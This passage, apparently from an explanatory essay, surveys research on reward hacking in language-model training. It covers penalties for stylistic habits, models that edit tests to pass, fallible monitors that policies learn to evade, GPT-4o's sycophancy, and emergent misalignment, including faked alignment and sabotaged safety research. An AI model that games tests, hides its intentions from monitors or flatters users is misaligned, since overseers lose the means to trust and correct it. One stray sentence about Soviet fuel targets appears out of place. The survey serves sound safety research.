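where *r*_RM is the reward model's score, *h*ⱼ is 1 if the judge finds habit *j* in the answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the penalties in force at that step. Baldo and colleagues set *λ* at 0.5.

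Suppose a reward model gives 1.6 to a counselling reply that opens with "Okay", repeats the patient's message at length and asks two questions at once, and 0.9 to a plain reply with one question. If the only penalty is 0.5 for stacked questions, the first reply still scores higher, 1.1 to 0.9. Adding penalties for the opening and the repetition lowers its score to 0.1. A penalty can therefore fail even when the judge applies it correctly, if the reward model overrates the habit by more than 0.5.

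Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling conversations and short stories, training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each. They estimated true quality with two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench's creative writing test for stories (scored from 0 to 100). The reward-model scores in the table are averages from steps 150 to 200.

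| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties lowered the score the reward model gave and raised the benchmark score, as expected if they removed undeserved credit. In both tasks, the final model trained with penalties scored higher than the best model trained without them, so early stopping could not have done as well. Randomly dropping rubric criteria, by contrast, had only slowed the decline.

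The habits were often trivial in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and almost every story came to include "galactic", whatever the prompt. By the end of training, more than 90 per cent of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that the method had identified in its own run. The replies averaged more than four of these habits each, compared with fewer than two with penalties.

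The same judge produced these counts and applied the penalties during training, so the counts would miss any habit the policy had learned to hide from it. The benchmark results are better evidence, but they also come from language models. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient in the counselling benchmark and scored the conversations. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same conversations, the advantage at the end of training was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM's scoring. This makes it unlikely that GLM was merely favouring replies that followed its own rules, but it doesn't show that patients or psychologists would agree with the scores.

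The improvement was also uneven. MindEval averages five ratings, including one for whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing. That rating rose by 1.14 points, about half of the total gain, while clinical accuracy and competence rose by 0.19. Most of the penalties concerned wording and structure, so they should have affected the naturalness rating most. The overall gain is less relevant to a developer who mainly wants sounder clinical judgement.

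Outside researchers can't repeat the counselling experiment, because the reward model is proprietary and Baldo and colleagues withheld the 10,000 training conversations to protect patients. The creative writing experiment used public prompts and a public reward model, and its similar result makes the counselling result more credible.

### What the growing list can miss

A habit has to spread before the method can penalise it. If a habit appears independently in 2 per cent of answers, a sample of 32 has about a 13 per cent chance of including it for two different prompts. At 10 per cent, the chance is 84 per cent. The writer must then recognise it as a fault. This delay does little harm with a word such as "Okay", which the training can later discourage. But if one counselling reply in a thousand gave dangerous advice, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that any of the 40 samples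 in a full run showed it for two prompts.

The penalties can also discourage good answers. Four of the 20 counselling penalties concern explaining why an exercise or technique works, despite the check for duplicates. If three of them apply to one explanation, the reply loses 1.5 points, even though some patients would want to know why the counsellor is suggesting a breathing exercise. The judge sees one reply at a time, so it can't distinguish an occasional explanation from a lecture the model gives to everybody.

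Dropping unused penalties keeps the judge's list short, but it risks the cycle that Jehiel and Newman described, in which a rule disappears because it has worked. The story-writing run includes a possible example. A penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25, and the method had to add it again at step 45. This did little harm because the method was still checking for new gaming and detected the problem again within 20 steps. A developer who had stopped checking would not have had that protection.

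### Retraining the reward model

A simpler remedy would be to use the list of habits to teach the reward model not to overrate them, then train the policy again without penalties. Baldo and colleagues tried this with the counselling model.

They paired answers from the earlier training that responded to the same prompt. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and had a high score from the original reward model, while the other triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original set of roughly 30,000 examples, so about a third of the combined training data targeted the known habits.

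The policy also gamed the retrained reward model. As before, its benchmark score rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept climbing. Adding evolving penalties to the retrained model again gave better results than using it alone.

Baldo and colleagues describe the habits found in the new run as mostly different from the earlier ones. This overstates the difference, since at least six of the 15 closely resemble habits on the first list. Stacked questions, long restatements of the patient's message and explanations of clinical reasons all returned. The repair therefore seems to have failed both to fully remove the old faults and to prevent new ones.

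Many of the original penalties were for padding, but the second penalty in the new run was for replies that were too short, such as ending a conversation with only "Night." Retraining may have taught the model to favour brevity too strongly, in which case correcting one distortion produced the opposite one. The penalty already in force could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

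Ordinary testing did not show that the repair would fail. The reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.48 per cent before retraining and 78.61 per cent afterwards. This test measures how often the model picks the better of two existing replies, but during training the model has to judge what a policy writes after thousands of attempts to raise the score.

There is a strong argument against relying on a single repair. The new pairs describe how the old policy exploited the old reward model. Once the reward changes, different answers score highest, and the policy moves towards answers that the repair data may not cover. Unlike a finished dataset, a method that uses the policy's current answers can respond to this shift.

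The experiment doesn't rule out a better single repair. People didn't relabel the new pairs, and requiring a high score from the original model may have passed on some of its other biases. More varied data might also have helped. But a developer would still have to know in advance which answers the new policy would produce.

Developers can also retrain the reward model repeatedly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold-standard reward model in place of human judgement and found that overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds of retraining. The gains began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. This suggests that evolving penalties help mainly because they keep correcting the reward, which retraining can also do. Penalties are quicker to introduce, because the developer doesn't have to retrain the reward model or restart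 the policy, but the judge has to read every training answer.

### Penalties when detection is exact

A penalty is easier to get right when software can determine exactly whether gaming took place. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task that allows this. The model must combine several numbers to reach a target. It submits its answer by editing a small program, and a second file contains the test that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can pass either by solving the problem or by changing the problem or the test.

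Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on about 15,600 sample solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2 per cent cheated. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the test. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, almost never cheated at the start of this stage but cheated on 96 per cent of problems by the end.

They repeated the training with a penalty *p* for cheating:

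- an honest pass earns 1;
- a pass obtained by cheating earns 1 − *p*;
- a failure earns 0.

With *p* at 0.25, cheating gets a reward of 0.75, so an honest attempt has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. With *p* at 0.75, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more, and all three sizes kept it below 20 per cent while the share of problems the model really solved kept rising. Some cheating may have persisted because a model that can't solve a problem still gets more reward by cheating than by failing.

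Instructions worked less well than penalties. Telling the model not to change the test quickly reduced cheating, but the stricter wording also reduced its share of honest solutions to zero. With penalties, honest solutions still earned their full reward, so the model kept its incentive to solve the problem.

The penalty also reduced a kind of cheating it didn't cover, which is the opposite of what happens when an agent switches to an unmentioned trick. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model could pass the visible tests by writing in the expected answers instead of a general solution. The share of passing solutions that relied on this fell from 38 per cent without a penalty to 15 per cent with the largest one. On harder problems from LeetCode, it fell from 14 to 3 per cent. But even with the largest penalty, the model cheated more on HumanEval than the original model, which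 had cheated on only 3 per cent of its passing solutions.

In this environment, a developer can detect cheating by comparing the files before and after the model edits them. A persuasive explanation can't change the result, and the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. Fuel use per kilowatt-hour had a similar advantage over most Soviet targets.

Even so, prevention worked better than penalties. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the initial training data, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems, the best result of any condition. They had to check every sample solution, but only once.

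### Penalties when detection is fallible

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on programming problems where it could interfere with the tests. They used imperfect detectors to decide when to penalise the model. One was a large language model given a general description of reward hacking but not told about the particular loophole. Another, called a probe, was a small classifier that took the Qwen model's internal activity as input.

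Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. Most runs with either detector still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole. For comparison, they simulated detectors that had the correct answer but randomly gave the wrong one. Simulated detectors that were right only 70 or 90 per cent of the time matched or outperformed the real ones, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

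A judge that consistently overlooks certain answers gives the policy a reliable way to earn the reward, as the weak judge did in the rubric experiments. Random mistakes don't, because the same trick will probably get caught next time. Wong and colleagues calculate that with the simulated 90 per cent detector, gaming would earn about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real detector with the same initial accuracy can't maintain that difference once the policy has found the kinds of gaming it consistently misses.

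Average accuracy can hide such blind spots. On *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, the best general-purpose language models exceed 93 per cent accuracy overall. But the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two of the benchmark's sources than on the other four. If a developer's task resembled those two sources, the detector would be much less accurate than it is overall.

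A stronger penalty doesn't solve this problem. Wong and colleagues found that interventions that gave the policy more information about the detector suppressed gaming better but also led to evasion more often. When the detector dominates the reward, the policy can gain more reward by avoiding detection than by doing the task. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier research, which found that penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues gaming.

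Baldo and colleagues' judge is fallible too, but its task was easier in some respects. It checked for specific habits of style instead of any form of cheating, and the list changed as the policy did. Many of the habits were also easy to give up, since a counsellor can stop saying "Okay" without learning a new skill. A programmer who can't solve a problem has a stronger reason to keep looking for a way round the test.

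Better design can make fallible detectors useful. Wong and colleagues applied their findings to medical conversations, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and to biographies, where it could invent facts. Some of the improved detectors brought gaming back to its level before training. In the programming task, adding easier problems also reduced gaming, with or without a detector, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often.

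## Two cases from AI developers: user ratings in GPT-4o and chat training at Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' ratings. That November, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that ordinary safety training had corrected misbehaving models in conversation but left much of their misconduct on other tasks. Anthropic's evidence comes from experiments, while OpenAI's case lacks a controlled comparison but involves a product that 500 million people used every week.

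### The rating signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of its users and fresher data.

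OpenAI added the rating signal to improve the model, not to stop gaming. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer, so the ratings are informative. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and agreeing is often easier than giving better advice. OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

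An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply to a poor business plan 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of three training changes shifts the difference by 0.12 in favour of flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after two, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.06, so training makes flattery more likely. A developer who tried each change separately would see the candid reply win every time. OpenAI likewise reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. It doesn't give the weights for its rewards, so outsiders can't tell how closely the example matches what happened.

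### What the tests missed

OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it, and most of the results were good. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the update.

However, OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so good ratings in the tests were weak evidence that it had improved, because both sets of ratings probably shared the same error.

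Expert testers provided a more independent check. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks included no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

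The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was endorsing people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as paying compliments. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

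OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published on 29 April, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy praise for a bad plan and regret following it a month later, but the button records only the first reaction. The later account, which OpenAI describes as an early assessment, attributes the sycophancy to several changes. Because OpenAI withdrew all the changes at once, the return to normal doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

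OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to test models before release. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results looked good.

A release check differs from an added reward because the training algorithm doesn't adjust the model to pass it. A developer who keeps choosing the version with the best sycophancy score is still optimizing for that score to some extent, but probably much less than training would. Both accounts appeared within a week of the withdrawal, so they describe plans rather than results. Neither gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update.

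### How gaming spread to other misconduct

The Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, began with coding tasks that a model could pass without solving them. For example, a program might stop itself before the tests ran, so that none could fail. The researchers made sure the models knew about such tricks by describing them in the instructions or by training the models on documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing.

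The models learned to game the tasks, and their behaviour also got worse elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists some of the consequences: the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share their developer's aims and sabotaged safety research. The coding tasks did not reward any of this behaviour. Researchers call the pattern, in which training on a narrow fault produces much wider misconduct, emergent misalignment.

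MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding the cheating strengthens the other behaviour too. If so, a developer can't judge the harm a gameable test does by looking only at the programs that pass it. In the factory example, false log entries wasted the worker's effort but didn't make the worker more likely to misbehave in other ways, such as stealing.

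### Safety training that covered only conversations

Anthropic's researchers then gave these models ordinary safety training, which uses human preferences to reward good answers to chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconduct fell to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model had to carry out a job, often with software tools. At that worst rate, a model that had misbehaved in 20 of 100 such jobs before the safety training would still misbehave in 14 afterwards.

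The safety training rewarded good conduct only in conversation, so a model could earn the reward however it behaved elsewhere. Much of the good conduct didn't spread to other tasks, even though misconduct had spread from coding. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that safety training on more diverse tasks was an effective remedy, which supports the view that narrow coverage was the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues found a milder version of the same limit. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Harmful answers almost disappeared. They were about ten times as common when the researchers told the model to put its answers in a Python code template, but still made up only 0.41 per cent of the total.

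Mixing the two kinds of data from the start left a much larger hidden problem. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but with the Python template 22.3 per cent were harmful. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have judged the two models about equally safe.

The cue can be as incidental as a hobby. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were harmful recipes, all for fish dishes. Afterwards, 8.7 per cent of GPT-4o's replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues trained these models to imitate examples, so the rates may be different in reinforcement learning, which rewards models for what they do.

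### Weight and coverage

OpenAI's and Anthropic's problems needed different remedies. In GPT-4o, user ratings and the primary signal scored the same replies, so the result depended on their relative weight. OpenAI could have reduced the weight on ratings or left them out. Anthropic's safety training was already strong enough in conversations, where misconduct had fallen to zero. Giving it more weight there would not have rewarded the model for behaving well on other tasks. The researchers needed to train on more kinds of task, much as Medicare had to count privately insured patients to give hospitals a reason to prevent their readmissions.

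The two problems also require different tests. GPT-4o's sycophancy appeared in everyday conversations, where a test for sycophancy could have caught it. Anthropic's models behaved well in chat, so even an excellent chat test would have missed the misconduct that remained outside it. A method that writes new penalties during training, like Baldo and colleagues', would also miss that misconduct if it sampled only conversations.

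### Rewarding good conduct alongside the gaming

Rewarding good conduct while a model is gaming might work better than correcting the model afterwards. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained it to follow a short list of written rules, including one against gaming an evaluation. This training used documents about the rules, sample answers, and a reward from a judge that checked whether answers followed the rules.

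They then trained the model on coding tasks that it could game, and tested it on new problems whose tests contradicted the task, so it could pass only by gaming. On one set of these problems, gpt-oss-20b without the rule training gamed 3 per cent of the time before the coding training and 38 per cent after it. The rule-trained models also learned to game. Continuing to reward them for following rules on separate questions during the coding training did not reduce the gaming.

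After the same coding stage, the rule-trained models still gamed less than the original model on short written tasks, which were unlike the coding problems. The effect of the rule training therefore lasted, except where another reward worked directly against it. Khursheed and colleagues did not apply the judge's reward to the gameable coding tasks. Doing so would be closer to Khalifa and colleagues' penalty for cheating, which worked when software could detect the cheating exactly.

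In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only those they had rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests and the rule-trained models to 60 per cent. By step 120, the rates were about the same. Rewarding rule-following on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, and the rate ended at 65 per cent.

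Training on rules also made the models more likely, before giving a harmful answer, to write reasoning that the rules did not apply. The rule-trained models did this before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. In the coding experiment, automated monitors also caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' gaming. A reward for good conduct that fails to stop gaming may therefore make the gaming harder to detect.

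### Telling the model that gaming is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried changing the instructions while keeping the reward the same. During training, they told the model that gaming the tests was acceptable in these tasks. They left this statement out when they later tested the model. Dubiński and colleagues report that this method, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent.

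The idea is that an action can teach different lessons depending on whether it is allowed. A pupil who copies from a book in a closed-book test and gets a good mark learns that breaking the rules gets results. If the teacher allowed books, the pupil learns only that the book is useful. Similarly, a model with permission to game the tests can earn the reward without becoming more likely to break rules elsewhere.

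Judging by Anthropic's figures, permission seems to have worked better than chat-based safety training, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the 70 per cent left after safety training was the worst result on individual tests. Permission also doesn't stop the gaming, and Jose and Stastny note that it can speed it up. A developer who wants programs that work still needs better tests or a penalty for gaming. Permission may be most useful for protecting against the effects of gaming that those measures miss.

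*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

Models tend to tie behaviour to the context in which they learned it. This limited the chat training, because the good conduct it taught was tied to conversations. Inoculation prompting uses the same tendency to tie misconduct to a statement that users aren't expected to type, so the misconduct can return if somebody does.

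Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with instructions to do so. When they repeated those instructions after training, 21.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In another experiment, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought out an unwanted persona, even though that instruction meant the opposite of the one used in training.

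The method may have worked well at Anthropic because its models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on trivia answers that included the reasoning behind them, it gave misaligned answers 3.1 per cent of the time under the original instructions, compared with 18.4 per cent in an earlier run without reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers instead added the permission to finished attempts and trained a model to imitate them, the method did not prevent the wider misconduct.

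### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny repeated the main experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and running each condition five times. In runs where the model learned to game the tests, the gaming rate reached nearly 100 per cent, and misconduct rose at about the same time. Models given permission to game did so just as much, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to game.

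They also tested giving permission earlier. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described gaming as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then described gaming favorably, even when challenged, and approved of its own examples. But once it learned to game, it behaved worse than gaming models trained without the documents or permission. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

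Part of that difference existed before reinforcement learning began, because the documents alone had raised misconduct on one of the tests. The difference remained significant when that test was excluded. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between gaming and misconduct instead of breaking it. A model's answers about gaming therefore poorly predict how training on gaming will change the model.

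The result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and other attempts have had less clear results. Jose and Stastny cite a replication on different open models that found no measurable benefit from permission. In some other experiments in 2026, models learned to game coding tasks, but their wider behaviour changed inconsistently or hardly at all. Emergent misalignment from gaming is a real risk, but whether it occurs seems to depend on the model and the details of training.

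Africa and Holmes tried to stop users from bringing the misconduct back. They replaced the English statement with a new word, which the model learned before the main training, and removed that word before release so that nobody could type it. In a Qwen model trained to game simple tasks, repeating the English statement produced misaligned answers 14.7 per cent of the time. When the model was trained with the new word instead, the English statement produced them only 1.6 per cent of the time.

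The new word didn't work for sycophancy. After training on examples of agreement with users' wrong answers, the Qwen model agreed with such answers 29.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 27.4 per cent with the new word and 17.7 per cent with an English statement. Neither helped on another model, OLMo. These questions had a known right answer, which makes undue agreement easy to identify. Much of GPT-4o's sycophancy concerned people's doubts, anger and plans, where a developer would first have to decide how much agreement was too much.
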